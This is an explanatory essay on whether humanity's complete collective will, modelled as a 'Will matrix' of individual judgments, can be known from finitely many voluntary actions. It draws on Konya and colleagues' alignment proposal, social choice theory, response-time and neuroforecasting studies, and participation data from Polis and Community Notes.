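# Whether humanity's complete collective will can be known from finitely many voluntary actions

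## The claim that the complete will of humanity cannot be known

The term "will of humanity" refers to what each living person wants the future to be like. Political philosophers have argued for centuries over whether a people has a will of its own. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have since taken up a practical version of the question, because they want powerful AI systems to act on what people at large want, not only on what the systems' makers want. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) proposed making the will of humanity the target for the most powerful systems people build. Today those systems are governments, large companies and international bodies, and later they may be AI systems.

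Under the proposal, an international organisation funded by its own endowment would gather a worldwide record of what people want and publish it free of charge. Institutions and the developers of the most capable AI would build that record into their decisions. The justification is that humanity ought to keep and enlarge its power to choose its own future, and that a system aimed at anything else may reduce that power. Early forms of the tools already exist. In Taiwan, people used Polis, a website where participants post short opinions and vote on one another's, to influence policy on ride-hailing. UN peacemakers used a similar product, Remesh, in Libya. Andrew Konya, the paper's lead author, works at Remesh. Researchers still cite the paper, for instance in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026).

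One of the paper's key claims is that the will of humanity "can be sensed and used for alignment", which means getting a system to pursue what people want. The paper later lists "not fully knowable" among that will's properties. Both can be true, since it is possible to measure part of something without measuring all of it. How much of the will would remain unknown depends on what the will is and what counts as knowing it.

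### From one person's will to a table

Konya and colleagues start their account of a single person's will from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) headed *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, Hobbes describes deliberation as a shifting series of desires, aversions, hopes and fears about an act, which ends when the person either acts or gives the act up as impossible. He defines the will as "the last appetite in deliberating". If a homeowner wavers all week about selling and signs a contract of sale on Friday, she willed the sale on Friday. Her wish on Tuesday to keep the house was, for Hobbes, only an "inclination", because no action came of it. Hobbes also says that "will" means "the act, not the faculty", so a will in this sense is an event, and there is one for each voluntary act or deliberate omission.

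Konya and colleagues define individual will much more broadly, as a person's "complete set of final deliberate judgments" across all possible futures. These judgments determine what the person would voluntarily do in any situation. They reason that technology and organisation can give small actions far-reaching effects, as when someone presses a launch button or followers act on a leader's statement, so a person's will should extend as far as such effects could.

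Much of the later argument depends on this step. Under Hobbes's definition, nobody has more wills than actions, and each will has an action as evidence of it. The will can go beyond that evidence only if it also covers futures that a person has never had to choose between. *Chain of Alignment*, a follow-up by Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), describes will as considered desires for the future "expressed through voluntary action". Read strictly, that wording would limit the will to what people have already acted on, but the paper cites the 2023 definition, and any change is probably unintended.

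The will of humanity is then the set of all these individual wills at a given moment. Konya and colleagues considered including only the parts that are coherent, or that resulted from collective deliberation, but decided against it. They thought it ethically dubious to begin by excluding part of anyone's will from what powerful systems are supposed to serve.

So that a computer can store this set, they arrange it as a Will matrix, a table with one row per person and one column per item. An item is anything that describes a feature of a possible future, such as a sentence, a passage of scripture, a video, or a virtual-reality tour of a redesigned city. Each entry measures how far the item agrees with that person's will. The invented example below has three people and four items, with entries from −1 (the person's will is wholly against the item) to 1 (wholly for it).

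| | No cars in the centre | Free buses | No tax rise | Market hall still stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bashir | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Carmen | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the town has two plans. Both bring free buses, raise taxes to pay for them, and leave the market hall alone, but one bans cars from the whole centre and the other from half of it. A second set of numbers records how well each item fits each future. The four items score 1, 1, −1 and 1 under the full ban, and 0, 1, −1 and 1 under the half ban.

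A future's score for one person is the sum, over all items, of the person's will entry for the item times the item's fit with that future. If wᵢⱼ is person i's will entry for item j, and mⱼₖ is the fit of item j with future k, the score is Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·mⱼₖ. Anna's score for the full ban is (1 × 1) + (0.5 × 1) + (−0.5 × −1) + (0 × 1) = 2. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| | Full ban | Half ban |
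|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 1 |
| Bashir | 0 | 1 |
| Carmen | 2 | 1.5 |

The formula has a weakness that affects how useful a "complete" matrix would be. If somebody adds a fifth item, "A traffic-free town centre", Bashir's score for the full ban falls from 0 to −1, although Bashir's will has not changed. The score falls because the new column repeats an old one, which is then counted twice. Scores therefore depend on who wrote the list and how often they repeated themselves. If the list is infinite, the sum need not converge.

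### Many wills and one verdict

The scores measure how much each plan is worth to Anna, Bashir and Carmen, but choosing a plan for the town also requires a rule for combining them. Adding the scores favours the full ban, by 4 to 3.5. A rule that considers only whoever does worst favours the half ban, because its lowest score is 1 and the full ban's is 0. A rule that turns many individual wills into one collective score or decision is called an aggregation function. Konya and colleagues say that any system acting on the will of humanity needs one, but they decline to say which is right and list the choice among their open problems. They use plain averages in an appendix, but only to make an example concrete.

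The disagreement between rules is an old finding of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, illustrate it with seven voters. Four rank candidate a above b above c, two rank b above c above a, and one ranks c above b above a. Two common voting methods pick different winners from these ballots. If the candidate with the most first places wins, a wins with four. If each voter gives two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third, b beats a by 9 points to 8.

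Revel and Pénigaud take this as one of several reasons to call the collective will indeterminate. In their view, a procedure can yield a reasonable picture of it, but no collective will exists apart from some procedure for producing one. If they are right, someone who knew every entry in the Will matrix would still not know what humanity as a whole wants. That would not affect the claim that the complete will is unknowable, because the claim is about the matrix of individual wills, not the collective verdict.

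Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew a related distinction in *The Social Contract* (1762), in the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*. The will of all includes private interests and is "no more than a sum of particular wills", while the general will concerns only the common interest. The Will matrix contains the particular wills that would be summed to form the will of all. It is not the general will, which people can fail to see even when each of them wants what is good. *The will of all*, a University of Waterloo teaching note, says that what is in the common interest is a matter of fact, and that most people may not know it. Recording more of people's choices would not necessarily reveal such a fact.

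Rousseau did think the general will could be derived from particular wills by removing "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another". In the table above, Anna's −0.5 and Bashir's 0.5 on taxes cancel, so the column averages 0, as it would if nobody cared about taxes. He also required that citizens have adequate information and not communicate with one another. A website where they read and rate each other's opinions largely fails the second condition.

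The phrase "will of humanity" invites confusion between these things. Aviv Ovadya, one of the paper's authors, supports its general direction but raised this concern in an appendix. Ovadya wrote that talk of aligning the future with the will of humanity could wrongly imply that humanity is "a monolith with a coherent set of goals". Ovadya also worried that readers would take a "will of humanity signal" to be sufficient by itself, even if it came mostly from polling and lacked the context of a real deliberative process. A reader who sees only the phrase would not learn that the main text describes no such monolith. In its account, no two people are likely to have identical rows, and many rows are likely to conflict.

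### The argument

The case against complete knowledge takes up one short paragraph of the paper. Laid out as steps, it runs:

1. Observers can sense human will only through voluntary actions.
2. People can perform only finitely many voluntary actions, whether one person in a lifetime or everyone together in a given period.
3. The dimensions of the will of humanity have no clear upper bound.
4. So there is "no clear way to know the complete will of humanity".

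Konya and colleagues use "sensing the will" to mean learning an entry of the matrix by observing a voluntary action. They imagine a person looking at an item beside three buttons. One button makes the future the item describes more likely, one makes it less likely, and one does nothing. If the person understands this, a click gives direct information about one entry. The will is defined as whatever determines voluntary actions, so it almost follows that these actions are the only evidence of it.

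Time limits how many actions people can take, since even a quick considered click takes a few seconds. The paper estimates that sensing the whole matrix would take more than 30 lifetimes, even if each person contributed only one item.

The number of living people is large but finite, so the lack of an upper bound comes from the columns. There is no obvious limit to the features a future might have, or to the dates at which it might have them. "The market hall still stands in 2030" is one item, "the market hall still stands in 2031" is another, and Bashir may care about both.

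The conclusion follows from finite evidence and an unending table only if each action reveals a limited number of entries and the unobserved entries cannot be worked out from the observed ones. The second condition is more doubtful. Konya and colleagues allow in footnotes that even an infinite matrix might be perfectly knowable from finite observations if it has finite rank, meaning that a fixed number of underlying factors determines every entry as a weighted sum. They also write "no clear upper bound" and "no clear way", which is weaker than saying that no bound or way exists. Their paragraph gives a reason to doubt that the complete will can be known, but it does not prove that this is impossible.

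The matrix also changes over time, which is a further difficulty that the argument does not rely on. People are born and die, change their minds, and think up futures that nobody had imagined. Observations from January and June therefore belong to two different matrices, and anyone who combines them assumes that the entries did not change in between. This would be a problem even if the list of items were short.

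### What knowing the will could mean

Konya and colleagues move between at least three meanings of "know". In the footnote on rank, they describe a matrix as "perfectly knowable". Their practical proposal only approximates the matrix, using a statistical model to supply most of the entries. When they discuss how to use people's limited attention, they recommend sensing whatever the intended user needs, so a legislature passing a few lasting laws would ask about different things from an AI system taking millions of actions a minute.

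Exact recovery means learning every entry of the Will matrix without error. Approximate recovery means learning every entry to within a stated error, say 0.2 on the scale used above. Sufficient knowledge means knowing enough to choose between the available options, whatever the unknown entries turn out to be. Unlike the other two, it depends on the decision and the aggregation function.

A survey result can be useful even if it falls short of approximate recovery. In *Chain of Alignment*, members of the US public voted on sets of objectives for how a chatbot should handle questions about mental health, and support was 96% to 98%, give or take 2 points. The paper describes public support as an imperfect measure of public will. Even taken at face value, the figure describes the population as a whole and does not give the entry for any particular person who never voted. It may still be enough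 for deciding whether to adopt the objectives.

The town could easily choose between its two plans even if exact recovery were hopeless. The plans differ only in what they do about cars, so if the town decides by adding up scores, every other column adds the same amount to both totals and doesn't affect the choice. The same would be true of any number of further columns that fit the two plans equally. That leaves the three entries for cars, 1, −1 and 0.5, which sum to 0.5 in favour of the full ban.

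Approximate values of those three entries are enough if the errors are small. With an error of at most 0.2 on each, the sum cannot fall below 0.8 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.1, so the full ban still wins. With an error of 0.3, the sum could be as low as 0.7 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.1, and the town could not be sure that the ban wins. If the town decides by the score of the worst-off person, even exact values of the three entries are not enough, because it must also know how Anna, Bashir and Carmen each stand on buses, taxes and the market hall.

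## What counts as a voluntary action, and whether other signals count

The argument starts from the premise that observers can sense human will only through voluntary actions. Konya and colleagues require these to be "deliberate voluntary actions which have a mutually understood impact on the future", and somebody has to observe them. Elections are one of their examples, since a constitution sets out in advance what the votes will do. Market purchases are a weaker example because many are neither deliberate nor fully voluntary, and those that are give evidence only about items such as "this person owns this thing".

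They count their proposed online voting as voluntary if people willingly choose to take part, and as deliberate if people have enough time to consider an item before voting. They prove the condition about impact in an appendix.

### What the proof establishes

Suppose an AI system can take one of two actions. One would bring about item 1, the other would bring about item 2, and neither affects the other item. The system adds up everyone's entries for each item and takes the action whose item has the higher total. A voter whose entries are both 0 sees item 1 and clicks "agree", understanding that this makes item 1 more likely. The click changes the voter's entry for item 1 to some number c. This raises item 1's total relative to item 2's if c is positive. A "disagree" click records −c and has the opposite effect. In a variant, the voter picks one of the two items. The chosen item's entry then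 rises by b and the other's falls by b, which favors the chosen item if b is positive.

The system always follows the higher total, so a click changes the outcome only if it puts a different item in the lead. A click worth 1 for item 1 does this if everyone else's entries add up to 10 for item 1 and 10.4 for item 2, but not if they add up to 10 and 14. Konya and colleagues treat the rest of the total as uncertain, so a click makes item 1 "more likely" without guaranteeing it. With millions of voters, the increase in probability could be tiny.

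A footnote to the proof mentions a more serious complication. The proposal by Konya and colleagues relies on elicitation inference, which means using the answers collected to predict how people would answer questions they were not asked. One person's click can therefore also shift the predicted entries of other people. Konya and colleagues suggest that these shifts are small enough to ignore, but the effect on the total depends on their sum. If c is 1 and the model responds to the click by lowering 10,000 other people's predicted entries by 0.0002 each, those entries fall by 2 altogether. The total for item 1 then falls by 1, and clicking "agree" has made item 1 less likely. The designers of real models would have to check whether their models behave like this.

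Where the proof succeeds, it shows that a click has the effect the organisers promised. The click may still not match the voter's will, since c is just as positive for someone who clicks at random.

### Hard cases

Someone flicking through short videos performs hundreds of observable actions, each of which may affect what the app shows next. The user deliberates over few of them and has at best a vague idea of their effects, so by the paper's conditions these actions don't count as sensing the will.

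Compulsory voting is harder to classify. In Australia, people who fail to vote without a good reason face a small fine. If the relevant action is turning up, many Australians do not take part voluntarily. But they are free to mark any candidate or hand in a blank ballot. It seems more sensible to apply the test to the mark, which voters in these elections make voluntarily.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who takes a bad job because every alternative is worse does so voluntarily. On a thin account, such as the one in an essay from Liberty Fund (2015), even a person who gives in to the threat of a beating acts voluntarily. The act shows a revealed preference, which is a preference inferred from what someone chose when other options were available. Hobbes also counted acts done from fear as voluntary. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a worker's choice remains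 voluntary if the people who narrowed the worker's options had a right to do so. Serena Olsaretti criticised Nozick's view in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) and developed a different one. On her account, as summarised in *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008), an action is non-voluntary if the person does it because no alternative is acceptable by an objective standard such as well-being.

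Olsaretti (2008), in a reply also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, explains that this account is meant for deciding when people should bear some of the bad consequences of their choices. Applying it to the Will matrix would exclude a lot of evidence, most of all from the people with the fewest acceptable options. Ottonelli and Torresi (2023), in *Voluntariness and Migration*, use a similar test for migrants, and by that test many people who flee their homes do not move voluntarily. Their journeys are still evidence of which futures they want to avoid.

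The thin account keeps this evidence but makes it easy to misread. Suppose a worker's true entries are −0.6 for a dangerous night job and −0.9 for eviction, and the worker takes the job to avoid eviction. An observer using the pair-choice rule in the appendix, starting from zero with b = 0.5, would record 0.5 for the job and −0.5 for eviction. The order is right, but the job's entry is positive, so a system using the matrix would favour futures with more jobs like it.

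Olsaretti's account, which Bornschein quotes, makes voluntariness depend on the alternatives the chooser believes she has. Two people can therefore sign identical contracts, one because she likes the work and the other because she sees no way out, and only the first signs voluntarily. An observer who sees only the signatures cannot tell who signed voluntarily. Anyone applying the premise strictly would need evidence other than actions to decide which actions to count.

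Abstaining can also be deliberate, and Hobbes's definition covers omissions. In the appendix, however, skipping an item leaves its entry at 0, so a principled refusal looks the same as indifference. Abstention is therefore partly a missing-data problem.

The last case, a survey that changes nothing, fails the condition about impact. Konya and colleagues also say that a voter's belief in the impact must be true. Suppose two groups answer the same questions, each believing that its city council will act on the results, but only one council does. The answers are equally good evidence of what the two groups want, so whether the belief is true adds no information. The belief itself can matter, because it may make people take more care or give them a reason to vote strategically. Requiring it to be true looks more like a rule of fair dealing than a condition for good evidence.

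### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they care more about the difference between two options. The usual way to describe this is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up noisily in a person's mind until it reaches one of two boundaries and the person chooses. The drift v is how much more the person values one option than the other, and b is how much evidence the person needs before deciding. The chance of choosing the preferred option is 1/(1 + e^(−2bv)), and the average time is (b/v)·tanh(bv). With b = 1, and time in the model's own units, this gives:

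| Strength of preference, v | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Ten choices would rarely distinguish the second row from the third, since a person in either row would pick the same option nearly every time, but the response times differ by almost a third. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also argues that response times are most useful when preferences are strong and choices are too predictable to show how strong.

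Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, tested whether response times help predict choices. They used data from 100 people who had each made about 141 choices between some money now and ten dollars later. They fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the rest. The predictions were wrong 7.5% of the time using choices alone and 6.3% of the time with response times added, a small gain of about one extra correct prediction for every 80 choices.

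Response times may help more with groups. Suppose 100 people in each of two towns vote for or against free buses. In the first town everybody mildly favours them (v = 0.43), while in the second 80 people favour them more (v = 1) and 20 strongly oppose them (v = −5). With b = 1, about 70 people vote in favour in both towns, yet the average preference is 0.43 in the first and −0.2 in the second. Even unlimited anonymous votes could not distinguish the two towns, because both sets of preferences fit the data. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. Timing the votes helps, because votes on both sides take 0.94 on average in the first town, while in the second votes in favour take 0.76 and votes against take 0.38.

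*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proved that choices and response times together can recover the average preference even if each person answers only once. The proof assumes that the drift-diffusion model is correct and that everyone has the same b, so the method could give wrong results if some people are more cautious than others. The paper also tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people, with the names removed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, estimates from choices alone levelled off at about 0.993, and estimates that included response times reached 0.998. The target was itself estimated from choices, with each person's choices kept together, so in this test response times made up for not knowing who had chosen what. The method gives the average of a column of the Will matrix but not the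 entries in it.

Response times can also help predict choices that nobody has observed. *Time will tell*, by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, first circulated in 2018, gives a formula for this. If someone has chosen repeatedly between a bus and a tram, and between a bus and a train, the formula uses those choices and their timing to predict how often that person would pick the tram over the train. It assumes that the randomness in choices works the same way for every pair.

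Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, used response times to undo the effect of a default answer. About 600 people had said whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. The share refusing was 30.3% when the answer was preset to yes, 34.2% when it was preset to no, and 33.5% when nothing was preset. The researchers used the answers and response times from the two preset versions to predict the share for the third. They predicted 33.8%, while averaging the two preset shares gave 32.3%. But each group had only about 200 people, so each share has a standard error of more than 3 points and the close match could easily be luck. They also report that their method did better in resampled versions of the data.

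People can choose quickly for reasons other than strong preference. Benkert and colleagues give the example of choosing between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar, a choice that is quick because it is easy. People also answer quickly when they go by instinct. For the Will matrix, this means a very fast click might show a strong will or no deliberation at all.

### Gaze and brain activity

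The case for counting gaze is weaker. In some versions of the drift-diffusion model, the drift depends on which option the person is looking at, so eye movements help to predict the choice. But if looking at an option makes people more likely to choose it, gaze is partly a cause of the choice and only partly a sign of what they wanted beforehand. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reports that gaze and response times add information beyond people's answers, but in a perceptual task, which is about what people see rather than what they want.

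In one study, brain activity predicted which films a crowd would fund slightly better than people's choices and ratings did. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. One decision, picked at random, counted for real money. Weeks later, half the films had reached their funding goals. The group's choices and ratings predicted which ones with 52.9% accuracy, no better than chance. Activity in a few chosen brain regions predicted them with 59.1% accuracy, or about 21 of the 36 films instead of 19. The figures were similar in a second group of 32 people, at 55.8% and 61.1%.

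The pattern was reversed for the participants' own choices. What they said about the films afterwards predicted their funding decisions with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for brain activity alone. Combining the two gave 85.7%, so adding the scans did not improve the prediction. A questionnaire would therefore have been more useful than a brain scan for filling in one person's row of the Will matrix.

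In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) scanned the brains of 32 people viewing film projects and 33 watching videos, and compared the scans with the preferences of much larger groups online. The figures below show how much of the variation in popularity each kind of data accounted for.

| | Scanned group's choices | Brain activity | Both |
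|---|---|---|---|
| Film projects, 2,956 people online | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Videos, 992 people online | 0.5% | 22% | 23% |

For the film projects, choices did about as well as brain activity (19% for choices, 21% for brain activity) when the online group resembled the scanned group in traits such as age and education. When it didn't, choices fell to 8% and brain activity held at 23%. These numbers are rough, since there were only 36 projects and 32 videos. The online participants' stated preferences also had no effect on which films got made or which video came next, so under the conditions of Konya and colleagues, their answers would not count as sensing the will either.

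The useful signal came from the nucleus accumbens, which responds early to the prospect of something good. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which the researchers link to weighing considerations, helped predict what individuals chose but not what the crowd preferred. In Hobbes's terms, the signal that generalized to other people reflected an early appetite, not the last one. This signal may predict what a crowd will do while missing the considered judgments that Konya and colleagues call will.

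### Evidence of the will, or expression of it

One response to these studies is that a signal can be evidence of a will without expressing it. If someone's judgments determine their actions, those judgments may also leave other traces, such as a long hesitation, that an observer can learn from. This seems right, but actions are still needed. All of these studies used choices or stated preferences to work out what the other signals meant or to check the results. Without them, nobody would know whether a burst of brain activity was a good or bad sign for a film.

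The opposite response is that such signals measure something the person has not endorsed. Suppose Anna and Carmen both agree that the town centre should have no cars, Anna after two seconds and Carmen after forty. A system that used the times might record 0.9 for Anna and 0.2 for Carmen. But Carmen may have thought hard and ended up fully convinced, and she never agreed to have her vote count for less. The town could satisfy the condition of mutual understanding by telling everyone that it times their answers. But Carmen could then click faster to give her vote more weight, and her speed would become another deliberate action, as open to strategy as a vote.

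If "sensing" means learning an entry from a voluntary action, the premise is true by definition. But it then doesn't rule out observers learning entries in some other way, which the argument needs to do because its conclusion is about what they can know. As an empirical claim, the premise is too strong. Response times slightly improve predictions of individual choices and can reveal averages that anonymous choices hide, and brain scans have modestly improved some forecasts about groups.

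Counting only voluntary actions works best as a rule about consent, under which powerful systems should act only on what people have knowingly put forward. The rule is reasonable and would explain why a vote must have a real impact. But it restricts what a system may use, not what an observer can find out, so it cannot by itself show that there are limits to what can be known.

The argument still holds if we replace "voluntary actions" with "observations of people", because those are finite too. A choice among three buttons carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, where one bit is enough to answer an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Timing the click to the nearest millisecond, within a ten-second limit, adds at most 13.3 bits, and far less in practice because response times are noisy. A scanner collects much more. In the crowdfunding study, it took an image every two seconds, or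 about 290 per person over 36 films. But each film took about 16 seconds, and every further item would take more of somebody's time.

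## How many actions there are, and how many questions

Konya and colleagues reach their estimate of more than 30 lifetimes by assuming that everyone alive contributes one unique item and can give a deliberate answer to any item in ten seconds. With 8 billion people there are 8 billion items, so the matrix has 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns.

Each person fills in one row. At ten seconds an item, that takes 80 billion seconds, or about 2,500 years. World life expectancy is about 73.8 years, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*, so one row takes 34 lifetimes. If everyone answered day and night for a year, each person would get through about 3.2 million items, and together they would fill 0.04% of the matrix. Someone who gave the task ten minutes a week would need about 2.6 million years to finish a row.

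Konya and colleagues call the ten seconds optimistic, but users of Polis are slightly faster. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with 113,000 participants. The median first session had 28 votes and lasted 239 seconds, or roughly 8.5 seconds a vote. Some of those votes were probably cast without much thought. The exact figure matters little, because halving it would still leave 17 lifetimes of work.

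### Why more participants leave more gaps

Each person needs time equal to the number of items multiplied by the time per item. The number of people doesn't directly affect this, because each new person adds a row of answers but also the time to fill it in. The difficulty is that each new person also adds an item, which everyone else then has to answer.

Suppose n people each contribute one item and answer a items. The matrix has n² entries and they fill a·n of them, so the share filled is a/n. With 100 answers per person, this gives:

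| People | Entries | Answers | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 1 million | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 100 million | 0.01% |
| 8 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 800 billion | 0.00000125% |

If the list stayed at 1,000 items however many people joined, each person could finish in under three hours. The figure of 34 lifetimes therefore depends on new people continuing to add new items. This assumption is partly unrealistic, because many people would write much the same thing and most write nothing. In Gelauff's data, only 15.8% of participants submitted a statement of their own.

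Even so, lists grow with participation. In early 2025 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used Polis to discuss what the area should be like in 2050. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) mentions that the discussion has been called the largest town hall in US history. The results page, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes, and Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* counts 3,940 ideas. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* includes an earlier, smaller Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green among its datasets.

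A much larger example is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts they find misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, 2025). The ratings form the same kind of table, though they are not judgments about the future. The figures below come from *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), whose data end in July 2024, and from a larger dataset in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025).

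| | People | Items | Answers | Answers per person | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling Green, earlier | 2,031 | 896 | 226,136 | 111 | 12.4% |
| Bowling Green, 2025 | 7,890 | 3,940 | 1,034,868 | 131 | 3.3% |
| Community Notes, to July 2024 | 583,285 | 437,396 | 35,081,488 | 60 | 0.014% |
| Community Notes, larger dataset | 1,153,498 | 1,869,267 | 132,958,960 | 115 | 0.006% |

In both cases the average person gave more answers in the larger dataset, and the share filled still fell. Between the two Bowling Green conversations the number of votes grew 4.6 times and the number of entries 17 times. (Moderators usually reject some ideas, so residents probably voted on more than 3.3% of the ideas they could actually see.)

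People answer only slightly more statements when the list is longer. Gelauff found that 10% more statements was associated with only about 2% more votes per person. If that pattern holds more widely, doubling the list raises each person's votes by 14%, and the share of the list they answer falls by 43%. The median participant answered 93% of the available statements in conversations with a short list and 15% in open-ended ones, but the median first session lasted 226 seconds in both. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the lists at random. They suggest organisers can count on about four minutes from most people, while the scenario of Konya and colleagues requires a whole year.

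### Bits instead of clicks

A yes-or-no click conveys at most one bit, and people can say much more than that in ten seconds. Information theory can measure how much more. In Twenty Questions, each well-chosen question halves the number of things the other player could be thinking of, so 20 answers, or 20 bits, can single out one thing among 2²⁰, about a million. Ten bits can single out one among 1,024.

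*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses this measure to estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister explained in an interview with The Transmitter that this means the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. The rates for other activities are similar, at about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 7 for good Tetris players and 12 for inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded.

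The estimate leaves out anything that makes no difference to the task, such as how hard the typist hits the keys. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which in their view carries most of a person's information. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report this objection and use the figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice. The objection matters less for the will, because Konya and colleagues count only deliberate actions.

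Estimates differ even for deliberate activity. Speech carries about 39 bits per second when measured by its sounds, but *What Needs to be Known* (2025) also cites an estimate of about 13 when measured by its words. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* estimates only 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental control that perceptual decisions require. The table shows the total for each rate over 80 years without sleep and compares it with the 8 billion bits in a row of 8 billion yes-or-no entries.

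| | Bits per second | Bits in 80 years | Rows' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no click every ten seconds | 0.1 | 250 million | 0.03 |
| Cognitive control | 3 to 4 | 7.6 to 10 billion | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Behaviour in general | 10 | 25 billion | 3.2 |
| Speech, counted by its sounds | 39 | 98 billion | 12 |

At 10 bits per second, a person could convey the contents of the row in about 25 years instead of 2,500. Even using only sixteen waking hours a day, they could finish within a lifetime. So for a fixed matrix of this size, the shortfall depends on how much information each action conveys, and there may be no shortfall.

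Nobody knows how to reach that rate in practice. People can say more per second by using sentences that settle many entries at once. If Anna says she opposes anything that brings more cars into a town centre, she has settled thousands of entries. But somebody has to work out which entries she meant and whether she would make exceptions, perhaps for ambulances. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a short sentence can convey so much because speaker and listener already share a language and a situation. An observer who relies on that shared background adds their own assumptions to what Anna said.

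Reading speed is another limit. Xie and Alanwar give 238 words a minute for non-fiction, so a ten-word item takes about 2.5 seconds to read, and 8 billion of them would take about 640 years. Someone who reads the items one by one therefore could not finish the list in a lifetime, however much each answer conveys.

Greater precision also requires more bits. The 8 billion bits are enough only if each entry is yes or no, but entries in the Will matrix are graded. To place an entry between −1 and 1 with an error of at most 0.2, an observer has to distinguish five levels, which takes 2.3 bits. The whole row then needs 19 billion bits, still less than the 25 billion. With an error of at most 0.01, there are 100 levels and the row needs 53 billion bits. If an entry can be any number between −1 and 1, recovering even one entry exactly could require infinitely many bits. A lifetime's behaviour may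 therefore be enough to recover a fixed row approximately even when it is not enough to recover the row exactly.

### Does the list of items ever end?

Konya and colleagues base their argument on a list with no clear upper bound, rather than on 8 billion items. They write that the list's size "tends towards infinity".

The list of items people have written down, like the list of all books ever written, can grow without limit but is finite at every moment. The complete will covers all possible futures, so it also includes items that nobody has written down yet. Whether there are infinitely many unwritten items depends on what counts as an item and on what the universe is like.

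Polis limits a statement to 140 characters. At about one bit of information per character, there are about 2¹⁴⁰, or 10⁴², plausible English statements of that length. That number is finite, but one person would need about 4 × 10³⁵ years to answer them all at ten seconds each. Videos and virtual-reality tours can hold far more information than 140 characters, so many more of them are possible.

Konya and colleagues discuss the physical limits in footnotes. If each item in a finite universe can hold only a limited amount of information, the number of different items is also finite. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the universe has at most about 10⁹⁰ bits available in matter, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity is included. No item could be longer than that, so there are roughly 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ possible items. But Lloyd's figure describes the universe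 up to the present, and a longer future could allow more.

Dates may also have a limit, because the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, may be the shortest interval that physics can distinguish. A year contains about 6 × 10⁵⁰ such intervals, so "the market hall is standing at this instant" could give that many items for a single year. The total over all years would be finite only if the future is finite. Konya and colleagues mention this condition but do not claim to know whether it holds.

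So "no clear upper bound" is a fair description, but the argument doesn't support "infinite". The difference doesn't matter in practice to anyone collecting answers one at a time, because they couldn't get through 10⁴² items either.

### Finite brains behind a very long list

Most of the items about the market hall are redundant. Suppose Bashir wants the hall to stand in every year up to 2100 and does not care what happens to it afterwards. His entries for "the market hall still stands in year Y" are 1 up to 2100 and 0 after that. If the future is endless, so is this part of his row, but one sentence describes it completely. The number of columns is therefore a poor measure of how much information a row contains. A better measure is the row's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest set of instructions that would generate it.

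There is good reason to think that such instructions exist and are finite, because Bashir's answers are produced by his brain, which is a finite physical object. A sufficiently detailed description of his brain, together with the rules by which brains work, would generate his answer to any item, including items nobody has written yet. If his answers also depend on circumstances, such as what he had read that morning, the description would have to include those too.

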